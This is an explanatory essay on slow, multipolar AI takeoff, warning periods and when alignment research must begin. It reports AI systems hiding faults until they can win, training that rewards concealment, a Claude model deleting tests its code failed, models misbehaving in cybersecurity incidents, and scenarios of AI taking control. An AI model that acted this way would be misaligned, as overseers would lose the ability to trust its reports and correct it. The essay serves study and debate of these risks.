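# Slow multipolar AI takeoff: what a decade or more of warning would change

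## What the scenario assumes

In a slow multipolar AI takeoff, governments, companies and the public see transformative AI coming at least ten years ahead, and no state or company gains a decisive lead during those years. Transformative AI here means AI whose effect on the world is at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. People who study the long-term risks of AI use the scenario to ask what the extra time would be worth. The extra time might let researchers solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It might also change which AI systems companies and governments deploy, and when.

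This hypothetical timeline uses dates to separate several intervals, not to forecast. In 2030, the American and Chinese governments, the large AI companies and most of the public accept that transformative AI is coming. In 2034, a system that schedules freight for several ports reports false stock levels for weeks, and pharmacies in three countries run short. Investigators trace the fault to how the developer trained the system. By 2036, the best systems do most mental work about as well as people do. Five companies in two countries sell them, none more than a few months ahead of the others, and armies, tax offices and power grids come to depend on them. In 2042, this dependence becomes so deep that no government could switch off or retrain the systems, though nobody notices when that point is reached. By 2047, AI far outperforms people in nearly every field, and everyone can see that people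 are no longer in control.

The warning period runs from broad recognition to the point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome. In the scenario, it lasts twelve years, from 2030 to 2042. The takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, runs from 2036 to 2047. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level. Someone who predicts in 2026 that human-level AI is ten years away has given a timeline, but hasn't said whether the takeoff after it will last a month or a generation. The scenario is multipolar because several states or companies hold comparable AI power and none can dictate to the rest. That would end if one of them gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals if it chose.

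### The point of no return

The end of the warning period is the hardest of these dates to fix. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, puts it at the day when people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it by much. He had career planning in mind, because a plan that produces results shortly before AI openly takes control may produce them years too late.

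Kokotajlo gives three examples of people losing control while they still appear to be in charge. In one, a developer has safely contained a superhuman system, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon build their own, and too little time remains to convince them of the danger. In another, which is closer to a slow takeoff, fairly weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy. Their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for aligning them, and they earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down. In the remaining example, which requires hardly any general ability, AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody listens to warnings. Kokotajlo adds that the loss of control may happen gradually over several years and may already have begun.

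In the scenario's invented history, seventeen years pass between recognition and the visible loss of control. Nothing done in the last five can change the outcome, so the useful warning period is twelve years.

### What counts as slow

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified AI takeoffs by how long they last. According to the research group AI Impacts, he defined a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Later writers have used "slow" more loosely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, write that a slow takeoff might take years or decades. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes it as gradual improvement over months or years, which is Bostrom's moderate case. Two people who both expect a slow takeoff can therefore differ by a factor of a hundred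 about how long it will last.

It is also unclear what would show that a takeoff had happened. *Takeoff speeds*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), defines a takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. He thought a slow takeoff more likely because a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build than the powerful AI itself. He argued that somebody will therefore build the worse version first, and that it will already transform the economy and the military balance.

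World output now grows by around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and one that doubles in a year grows by 100%. Even the four-year doubling in Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be the fastest growth the world has ever seen.

The definition also does not guarantee much time. A four-year doubling of output followed immediately by a one-year doubling satisfies it, and the two together take five years. Output doubles in four years if it grows by 5, 10, 20 and 45% in succession, and the first of those years would look like an ordinary good year. A government that waited for the statistics to show the acceleration might have two or three years left before the one-year doubling began.

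Christiano expected growth to speed up gradually, with world output doubling over eight years before it first doubles over two. Successive doublings of eight, four, two and one years would take fifteen years, so his slow takeoff can contain a decade of warning if people recognize growth of 9% a year as the sign. But he thought the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI was likely to be years rather than decades. A model by the researcher Tom Davidson, described in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, gives a similar result. It puts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Davidson considers "slow" the wrong word for this. A decade of warning is a good deal more than either of them predicts.

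### Output as a measure

Kokotajlo objects to dating these events by economic growth at all, because the point of no return might come years before world output first doubles within four years. He reasons that different AI abilities may cause faster growth and loss of control, with different delays. To speed up the whole economy, firms must design products, build factories and displace competitors that have already paid their fixed costs, and they need AI cheap enough to replace ordinary workers. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run would do little for growth, yet it might be enough to guide one faction to power. Rival superpowers could also keep their best AI off the market, so it would barely affect output.

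The length of the economic delay is uncertain. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates what he calls the "diffusion gap", the time between the first AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten.

Total output can be a misleading measure even without such a delay. According to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, AI may advance steadily but have no major effect on the economy until it is close to the transformative level, because its share of the economy starts so small. In a hypothetical example, AI accounts for 1% of world output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output then grows by about 6, 14, 42 and 113% in successive years, and no four-year doubling is complete before the first one-year doubling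 starts. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though the AI sector grows at a constant rate throughout. Anyone who watched that sector instead of the total could have seen the change coming five years before its share reached 1%, when it was a thousandth of 1%.

Kokotajlo also pointed to a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850, long after many peoples had passed the point of no return. One reply is that growth in the leading countries had already sped up. The Maddison project estimates that Britain's population grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14% in the five centuries before. Kokotajlo granted that this weakened his precedent. Christiano still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return, because firms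 can develop and release AI products much faster than they could earlier technologies.

Definitions of a slow takeoff differ partly because they serve different purposes. Kokotajlo would call a takeoff slow to the extent that five conditions hold in the period before the first possible point of no return: smaller AI failures give people something to learn from, the AI systems in use differ from one another, many people worry about the risk, progress is spread across several projects, and the world has already become strange. He admits that this definition has no precise test, but it describes what people hope to gain from a slow takeoff. It also combines conditions that can occur separately.

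### Three assumptions that can come apart

The scenario assumes that people recognize the takeoff early, that they then have a decade or more to respond, and that no power pulls far ahead of the rest. Each of these assumptions can hold even if the others fail.

People could recognise early what is coming and still have a short window. In Christiano's picture, everybody is well aware of AI by the time it becomes incredibly powerful, but the decisive changes still take only a few years. Recognition could also come late in a long window. If AI improved gradually for twenty years while governments took each release for another consumer product, there would be hardly any warning period, because that period starts with recognition. A decade of warning does not strictly require a slow takeoff. If people recognised in 2030 what was coming and human-level AI arrived in 2041, they would have had a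 decade of warning even if the takeoff then lasted a month.

Whether AI developers are closely matched is a separate question from how slow takeoff is. Five companies a few weeks apart could all go from human-level AI to something far beyond it in one summer, and the world would be multipolar throughout with no time for anyone to react. Conversely, one company might hold a three-year lead throughout a long takeoff. If research came to run ten times as fast, those three years would contain what used to be thirty years of progress, perhaps enough for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* gives a reason to doubt that such a lead would last. If the leader makes only 10% of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90% from public discoveries that its rivals can also use, general progress carries everyone forward, and the lead shrinks in calendar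 time as that progress speeds up.

The assumptions of a slow takeoff and a multipolar outcome are related. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, says a slower takeoff may allow better control but also makes a multipolar outcome more likely, which the guide counts as a drawback.

A decade of warning can come about in different ways. Progress may be slow because chips, money or ideas run short and every developer meets the same limits. The delay then does not depend on anyone keeping an agreement. Or developers may be able to go faster, but governments agree to hold them back, as in *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and co-authors, which Lawfare describes as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence. That delay lasts only as long as the parties keep to the agreement and can tell whether the others do. Governments also have to understand the technology's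 importance at the outset, or they will not agree to restrain it, whereas slow progress gives people time whether or not they notice.

### How the question arose

Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one. He modeled the speed of improvement as the effort put into making a system smarter, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. He expected effort to grow as AI approached human level and attracted money, and to grow faster once AI did most of the work of improving itself. He thought resistance would probably not rise enough to offset this. If takeoff is fast, one project may well end up in control, and the priorities seem fairly clear: to solve alignment beforehand and ensure that the leading project uses the solution.

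By 2021 some readers had begun to doubt that picture. One of them was half-persuaded by the case for a slow takeoff with many competitors, and asked what the priorities should be in such a world. The question appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources. The questioner was worried about competition. If safe AI cost 10% more to build, a few small laboratories might agree to pay, but a trillion-dollar company would do so only under heavy public pressure. Others thought a slow takeoff might help, because small accidents would frighten customers and regulators into demanding safer products. The questioner conceded that the technical problem gets easier if people have more than one try at it. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that alignment research was a top priority in either world.

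Four views have since emerged. One is that developers can find and correct problems as they deploy successively stronger systems. Another is that alignment research must start before the warning period begins, because it may take longer than that period lasts. A third is that the main danger is competition among evenly matched powers, which could ruin the outcome even if each system did what its owner wanted. Finally, some think a decade of warning will not happen by default, so governments have to secure it by agreement.

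## The view that problems can be found and corrected as AI is deployed

People who hold this view expect AI to become safe mainly because a long warning period gives people time to find and correct problems. The port-scheduling failure of 2034 in the invented history is an example. The developer loses customers, so it pays engineers to find out why its training rewarded false stock reports. Competitors who trained their systems in a similar way look for the same fault before their own customers find it. Regulators, who previously had nothing definite to write rules about, require a test for it. The builders of the stronger systems of 2036 therefore start with methods that have already worked on a weaker system, and inspectors know what to look for.

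Finding and correcting problems as AI is deployed only works if weaker systems have the same kinds of faults as stronger ones, if those faults cost money for someone who can make the developer fix them, and if the fixes carry over to the next generation. It also takes time, which a warning period of ten years or more would provide.

### Faults that appear early

Christiano's argument in *Takeoff speeds* that somebody will build a weaker version of a powerful AI first also matters for safety. People who expect a fast takeoff picture a world much like 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In that world, people would have little to learn from beforehand.

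Christiano considers the difference between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for a sudden jump. Their brains are similar, yet only humans do science, so a small improvement in AI might also bring an enormous gain in ability. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system as useful as they can, so they should find the valuable abilities early and in a weak form. He also argued that someone will build an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before anyone builds one that is great at it. If he is right, engineers will have weaker systems to practise on, but that does not guarantee they will fix the problems they find.

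Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher who had come to expect a slow takeoff, wrote in 2022 about what it would mean for people already studying alignment. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so the few people who already worry about it will do most of the research and should try to solve the problem directly. In a slow takeoff, commercial systems will show many aspects of the problem long before they can threaten anyone's survival, and companies will put far more people to work on it. Early researchers should then try to predict which parts industry will neglect and work on those. Shlegeris described this as a collaboration across time with later researchers, who will be more numerous but perhaps not careful enough.

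Shlegeris gave the example of methods in which AI systems help people check the work of other AI systems, or argue against each other in front of a human judge. He had once thought that only people worried about catastrophe would come up with these methods. By 2022 he expected companies to adopt the simple versions anyway, since a firm that trains systems to answer questions will naturally use its existing systems to evaluate new ones. The early research was still useful because it explored how far such methods could go before they broke down. He was unsure whether companies would ever push them that far.

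One critic doubted that industry's repairs would carry over to other systems. Suppose the engineers of a self-driving car notice that it is exploiting flaws in how they score its driving. They keep adjusting the scoring until they have 1,001 separate patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs. The car then behaves well most of the time, but the patches are useless for any other system. If every industry repaired its AI this way, ten years of commercial work would give the builders of the most powerful systems almost nothing they could use. This is a serious gap in the argument, but it also suggests that Shlegeris's early researchers should look for general methods that no single company has a reason to develop.

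### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) that there may be little reason to work on control in advance, because companies will deal with most faults as they arise. He expects AI to develop as energy and transport did, with many suppliers selling similar systems at similar prices and abilities growing no faster than customers can put them to use. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or an army and ignored its owners would be harder to remove. But Hanson points out that human managers and generals also stage coups, and he thinks the usual safeguards against them are mostly sufficient. As long as each venture is a small part of the world, losing it would mainly hurt its owner, and liability insurance could compensate bystanders.

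He argues for delay partly because people have usually needed to know how a system works in detail before they could control it. In *AI Risk Again*, he remarks that nobody in 1500 could have done much to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. He also argues that money invested now will pay for more research later. At a real return of 5% a year, a million dollars becomes about 1.6 million in ten years and 2.7 million in twenty. To justify spending the money now, a researcher today would have to accomplish more per dollar than a later one, who could study the actual machines.

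In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that one has to weigh waiting against the possibility of an early choice point, when a small effort would have an unusually large effect. He thinks the people who want to start early have to show that AI is such a case. They usually argue that a few breakthroughs could carry one system far beyond all others. He finds this implausible because progress across a field as broad as "mental tasks" averages out many small jumps. He is puzzled that people who reject the idea of a sudden jump still give early work such priority.

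A reader commenting on a forum *Linkpost* (2022) to Hanson's essay argued that Hanson should address why Christiano and many others still fear that AI will seize control even though they expect gradual progress. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* identifies a different disagreement, over whether software could quickly become so powerful that comparisons with disobedient managers no longer apply.

Hanson's argument also gets weaker as the warning period goes on. People in 1500 had no early tanks to examine, but by the time governments and the public recognise that transformative AI is coming, its immediate predecessors will probably be on the market, and engineers will be able to study the kind of concrete detail he wants them to wait for. His reasoning would then favour spending the money he told people to save.

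### Deploying early in order to learn

OpenAI also believes that people learn more from experience with real systems than from advance planning, but concludes that they should get this experience soon. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases a series of gradually stronger systems so that developers can find and correct faults while the systems are in use. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that many at the company consider short timelines combined with a slow takeoff the safest route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental ability.

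*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 post, explains the reasoning at length. Its two writers had no contact with OpenAI's leadership and did not fully accept the argument, but they found it better than they had expected. They think withholding a system may achieve little if a competitor releases something similar a few months later. Withholding also makes the next public release a bigger step. A company that improves its model every six months but releases nothing for two years gives its users four improvements at once. Release can also give researchers information about alignment, give governments something to regulate, and let people get used to living with AI. The post adds that the case for release depends on how confident the developer is that the system is safe.

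The central claim is that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems and regulators, who tend to react to events, are more likely to act. It might therefore make sense to reach AGI sooner if the takeoff would last longer.

Whether a pause now is worthwhile depends on how much time it would take away from the takeoff and how valuable that time is. A commenter on the post guessed that a six-month pause now would mean losing about three months later, because chips would keep improving in the meantime and developers would make up part of the lost ground when they resumed. On those figures, the pause is worthwhile unless a month during the takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another commenter thought a month during the takeoff was worth ten times as much for alignment research, in which case the pause would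 gain six months of research and lose the equivalent of thirty. Neither commenter measured anything, and the pause is worthwhile at a ratio of one but not at a ratio of ten.

The argument that faster progress now could mean slower progress later rests on the *hardware overhang*, the computing power that developers could use to train AI but haven't yet used. Suppose a government bans large training runs for five years while chip factories keep running. When the ban ends, a developer can train a far larger system without first building any intermediate ones. The post suggests that the overhang was probably smaller in 2023 than it would be later, since better chips or a sudden inflow of money might enlarge it. If developers used the hardware as it arrived, AI abilities would grow more evenly.

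The supply of AI chips has grown enormously since then, which fits part of this argument, because a company that had stopped in 2023 and resumed today would have much more hardware to jump to. But the argument assumes that the supply grows regardless of what developers do, when in fact they help pay for it. In February 2024 one critic observed that Altman's ambitions for chip production undercut OpenAI's own safety strategy. If the danger is too much unused hardware, a company can hardly reduce it by having more built. A commenter on the 2023 post noted that chip manufacture depends on a fragile supply chain running through several countries, so it may be easier to slow down than software. A slowdown that included the factories would build up much less of an overhang. The growth in computing power since 2023 can't settle the question by itself, because if the leading developers had held back,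 they might also have ordered fewer chips.

The post's other reason to hurry was that the leading laboratories of 2023 could agree to slow down more easily than a larger and more varied group could later. There were only a handful of them, all Western, and most acknowledged the risks.

Another objection is that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A commenter who accepted this still favoured acceleration, and used invented odds to explain why. If alignment is very hard and the technology allows a fast takeoff, he supposed that humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies accelerate and 1% if they don't. If alignment is merely tricky and the overhang matters, acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two cases are equally likely, the chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. Restraint gives better odds only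 if the harder case is at least about 98% likely. But this result comes almost entirely from assuming the jump from 5% to 50%, which is what the overhang argument was supposed to show.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect time for correction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly, but over decades. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

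Their prediction doesn't depend on AI research slowing down. In Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, a new ability passes through four stages before it has its full effect. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Some individuals adopt it and write simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations rearrange what they do around it, and in this example software might become extremely personal. Each stage has its own speed limit. Better models do little to speed up the last stage, because it may require new laws or agreement among many organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

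Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion happens only as those people learn to use it and change how they work. According to the guide, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its more deliberate "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after their release. Because of this distinction, Narayanan and Kapoor advise readers not to change their minds about the thesis when a new model is disappointing or surprisingly good.

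If the benefits and harms of AI come from its use, people have many opportunities to influence them after a system leaves the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry less about the speed of research and want most of the effort to go into how people deploy AI. They apply this reasoning even to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better AI systems. They think many limits on an AI system's power come from how much access, money and authority people give it, so it couldn't remove those limits by improving its own design. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement.

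Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about safety is largely separate from their argument that AI will diffuse slowly. They believe people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and that this requires no scientific breakthrough. They acknowledge that a reader may accept slow diffusion and still doubt this. In May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They conceded that slow diffusion gives limited reassurance about misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

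Proponents of this view therefore emphasize *resilience*, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. The Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the original essay, lists four kinds of measure: those that protect democratic institutions and civil society, those that build the technical and policy skills defenders need, those that would be useful however AI developed, and those that assume AI stays under human control. The alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI in few hands. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the reply to Thompson, calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends entirely on a single chokepoint.

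Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation has worked to some extent because bomb makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but it has still taken inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and occasionally force. They argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck, since the main techniques are public and rival states can match the best systems within months. If so, the hope that a few Western laboratories could set the pace of AI development has also weakened since 2023.

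They don't oppose every restriction. They think testing a system before release might give defenders time to prepare, and they consider export controls on chips a modest step. They set a higher bar for measures that restrict people because of anticipated harms, burden companies for what others might do with their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. They also admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, and they expect governments to resort to harsher and less effective measures if this continues. This concession is important because the case for correcting AI in use assumes that somebody will do the correcting, and governments may not take the opportunity that a slow spread of AI gives them.

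The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that AI will diffuse slowly, that the speed limits will hold, and that control is enough without alignment. It also disputes that society can wait to prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also write that they can't say what will come after the world they describe. Their framework is therefore mainly a guide to the early and middle years of a long takeoff.

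### Faults that use would not reveal

All these versions assume that a dangerous fault will become apparent while people can still correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, attacked this assumption in a written exchange about *Takeoff speeds* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that an AI able to hide its actions completely would come after one able to hide 95% of their meaning. But he argued that the weaker system would have a reason to do nothing, since its operators would catch it, while the stronger one would act. AI behaviour would therefore change suddenly even though the ability to hide had improved gradually.

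Yudkowsky thought the operators might even be pleased with the earlier stages. A system that has just begun to understand what people object to will avoid some of those things, and the operators will probably take this as a sign of good character. He compared the change to a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons produces 0.999 times as many in the next, the reaction dies away, and at 1.001 it grows. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size, while the second has grown to about 22,000 times its starting size. An engineer who had watched only the first reaction would not have seen anything like this growth.

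Faults can also stay hidden when no AI is deliberately hiding them. A critic of Shlegeris argued that companies will, by default, train systems to conceal their problems, because the usual methods reward answers that people rate highly. A wrong answer can earn a high rating if it looks right. Companies fix the faults that customers complain about, and the complaints stop. After ten years of this, most of the remaining faults may be ones that nobody notices.

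Shlegeris replied that people do notice when systems they use every day are slightly misaligned. He thought most machine-learning researchers would agree that Facebook's news feed pursued clicks in a way that people disliked. He also expected small AI catastrophes to make the danger more obvious. The critic answered that Facebook had changed its measure because users were unhappy. A feed that shows people only what they agree with is harder to recognise as a problem, because each user likes what they see. Outsiders still noticed this problem and put pressure on the company. The example suggests that independent investigators can expose some faults that customers miss, but it doesn't show how to find faults that investigators can't see either.

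A more technical reply is to use each generation of AI to check the next. The 2023 post on short timelines reports the hope that AI systems could do much of the alignment research, since people would find it easier to evaluate such research than to produce it. Today's models are too weak to threaten anyone's survival, so they could help to build slightly better assistants that are also safe, and those could help to build the next ones. This requires progress without large jumps and people who can recognise a good answer at every step. A commenter doubted that people could do so once the systems were smarter than their examiners, who would have to ask questions they couldn't answer themselves.

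Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that he expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as productive as they were, so the next doubling of its impact would take something like a year rather than weeks. But he thought later doublings might come faster, perhaps after six months and then three. If the intervals kept halving from six months, all the remaining doublings would fit into one year. Even this gradual progress would leave very little time for correction at the end, so people would have to rely on what they had learned in the decade before.

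Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on limits that work even if nobody detects a fault. A system that can't spend money or change its own permissions can do less harm, however well it hides its aims. But the limits would have to stay in place for years while companies and governments could save money by giving the systems more authority. In the invented history the limits don't last, and by 2042 nobody can switch the systems off.

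## The view that alignment research must start before the window opens

Byrnes, who answered the 2021 forum question, warned that a slow takeoff doesn't mean people can leave the alignment problem until later. Engineers can watch a program do something they don't want and still not know how to fix it. If alignment turns out like that, people who find faults early will know what is wrong but not what to do about it.

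He said nobody knows whether a slow takeoff would last long enough for people to solve alignment. A hundred years would be enough. Ten years might be enough if somebody immediately found a solution that was simple, cost nothing and was easy for others to understand. He thought it much more likely that people would need to have worked on the problem in advance. Developers would then have to agree that the solution worked and that using it was in their interest. That could add years or even decades, since standards committees are slow and governments and treaties are slower.

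A case from 2026 partly fits Byrnes's description. After its Claude models misbehaved in several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic investigated and found no single root cause. One fault, which it calls biased reasoning, had become less common in successive models, and it tentatively credits changes in training. So the company could reduce a fault without fully explaining it, which is better than Byrnes feared. But its audits before release had not revealed how badly misaligned the models were.

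Byrnes had another reason for starting early. In 2021 he counted about a dozen research programmes that might lead to human-level AI. If people knew which was safest, they could fund that one, but only while the others were still far from success. Once somebody publishes the code of a very powerful system, nobody can stop others from using and improving it. Since 2021, developers have committed so heavily to large neural networks that much of this choice is gone.

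### The alignment tax

Even if a solution exists, its *alignment tax* may also be too high for anyone to use it. This tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an AI system safely, compared with building an unsafe one that does the same job. Byrnes expected it never to be exactly zero.

A high alignment tax is dangerous in a fast takeoff because developers who accept it may lose the race to those who don't, while in a slow takeoff with many developers, all of them have to be persuaded to accept it. Byrnes thought every developer might accept a tax of 1% more training time, since companies want to keep control of their systems, fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and employ people who care about their children. He considered a tax of 100 times the computing power and three more years of tests before release much less promising.

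Suppose that training a system takes 100 days and a billion dollars' worth of computing. The low tax then adds one day and about ten million dollars, while the high one adds three years and a hundred billion dollars. In the invented history, the five leading companies are only a few months apart, so a company that spent three years on tests would fall far behind the others. A company with a five-year lead could do the same tests and still release first. Evenly matched companies can therefore accept only a small tax, unless they all agree to a large one. This makes the research harder, because researchers have to find a safe method that also adds little time or expense.

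### How early is early enough

Suppose the warning period lasts W years from recognition, solving alignment takes T years of research, and it then takes A years for every relevant developer to adopt the solution. If research starts s years before recognition, adoption finishes T + A − s years after recognition. It must finish within the warning period, so s must be at least T + A − W.

All the numbers here are invented. In the hypothetical timeline, recognition comes in 2030 and W is 12 years. If research takes 15 years and adoption takes 5, then T + A − W = 15 + 5 − 12 = 8, so research has to start by 2022, eight years before recognition. If research takes 6 years and adoption takes 3, the result is −3, so researchers could wait until 2033, three years after recognition, and still finish in time.

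Cutting the adoption time A from five years to one has the same effect as finding the solution four years sooner. A lower alignment tax would probably shorten A, because developers would have less reason to resist.

A head start also matters only if the problem is moderately hard. With a warning period of 12 years and 4 years for adoption, research that begins at recognition succeeds if it takes up to 8 years, and research that begins ten years earlier succeeds if it takes up to 18. The head start therefore changes the outcome only if the research takes between 8 and 18 years. Nobody knows how long it will take, so the case for early work depends on how likely one thinks that range is.

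### Whether ten years would be enough

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think the problem is much harder than that. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that building superintelligent AI, which would substantially surpass people in every ability, will probably have to wait a long time. Learning how to align such a system and bringing the field up to date with what AI can do could easily take "multiple generations of researchers". If two generations take fifty years, research would have had to start in 1992, 38 years before recognition, even if its results were adopted instantly. It is too late to start that early, so MIRI proposes lengthening the warning period by halting development, and it has drafted a treaty for this purpose.

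MIRI's main reason for starting early is that many of the problems don't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. People would have to solve them "on the first critical try", with the first system able to overpower its makers. Developers now improve their models by correcting their failures, which they can't do if a failure kills everyone. MIRI compares testing a weak system to judging whether somebody would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. A good theory might explain how behaviour in training relates to behaviour afterwards, but people could fully test it only by giving a system a real opportunity to take over.

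Extra years may not help with this. In the online discussion of *The Problem*, a defender of the argument imagined a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. However much experience the citizens have with the baby dragon, their methods must work the first time on the adult. The defender argued that they would face the same problem if the dragon matured in a decade instead of a day. Having a hundred dragons with different owners would not remove the problem either.

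The defender also gave an example in which 24 things change between the systems that can't overpower people and those that can. Careful researchers see early signs of 12 of them and imagine another 6 in advance, which leaves 6 that nobody has prepared for. If each of these 6 has an 80% chance of being harmless, a figure added here for illustration, the chance that all of them are harmless is about 26%.

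A critic in the same discussion agreed that no plan could avoid all risk, but denied that the methods would probably fail. The critic argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia even if nobody has tested it there, so anyone who claims that a safety method will fail in new conditions has to explain what about those conditions would make it fail. The critic accepted that the danger was serious if the AI was already working against its makers, because it would then hide its faults until it could win. But if methods for stopping systems from exploiting flaws in their scoring had kept working as systems slowly grew stronger, the critic thought those methods would probably still work after another tenfold increase in effective computing power. Christiano had made a similar objection to Yudkowsky. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but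 thought they could learn from experiments and failures before it.

The defender of the dragon argument replied that current methods were already failing, since a Claude model was deleting tests that its code didn't pass. But the critic had predicted only what would happen if researchers first fixed such faults and then proceeded slowly. Neither side can settle this by pointing to present systems, because none of those systems can yet overpower people. The dragon argument does show that a decade is useful only for what people learn in it, and that they may not be able to learn some of what they need to know until the end, though it doesn't show how much.

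Shlegeris has disputed the ten-year version of the claim. He understood Yudkowsky to believe that people would lose even if they paused for ten years with human-level AI to help them align something stronger. Another participant in the exchange thought this overstated Yudkowsky's pessimism, and guessed that he would still bet on people losing but at noticeably better odds. In this participant's account, Yudkowsky doubts that researchers would do what was necessary to keep such systems under control for so long. He also thinks alignment requires a kind of technical philosophy that AI companies are hardly attempting, and that ten years is rather short for it even with careful help from AI. The participant gave about a 60% chance that such work is necessary and that AI can do only part of it.

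### What AI assistants could add

The case for optimism is that ten years with capable AI would yield far more than ten years' worth of research. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes running 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed. They would do 100,000 years of work in one year, and within months could do more than the field has done so far. At first they would only have to align a slightly more capable system, as in the step-by-step plan reported in the 2023 post on short timelines.

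AI that speeds up research can change the earlier calculation a great deal. Suppose research needs 15 years at today's pace, adoption needs 5, and the solution must be ready by 2037. If AI makes research three times as fast from 2036, researchers do three years' work in the final year, and the latest start date moves from 2022 to 2024. If AI makes it ten times as fast, the date moves to 2031. But AI may speed up only some of the work. If it accelerates two thirds of a 15-year programme tenfold and the rest not at all, the programme still takes at least six years when the two parts must be done one after the other.

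MIRI calls plans to use unaligned AI to align superintelligence "unsound". The guess in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* is that even if takeoff goes well at first, most biological humans die or die out 10 to 80 years later unless somebody fully solves alignment early. This holds even if the AI is somewhat kind.

By 2026 there was some evidence about what AI could contribute to alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that reduced several safety faults in language models with very little human help. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026), agents worked on the harder question of how people could supervise models smarter than themselves. They looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and Anthropic reports that the agents outperformed human researchers.

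The largest of these studies, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to remove from small, openly available models. The faults included deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, wrote down a method before seeing any result, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The rules prohibited copying the behaviour of a stronger model or using the test questions, and another copy of Claude checked the code.

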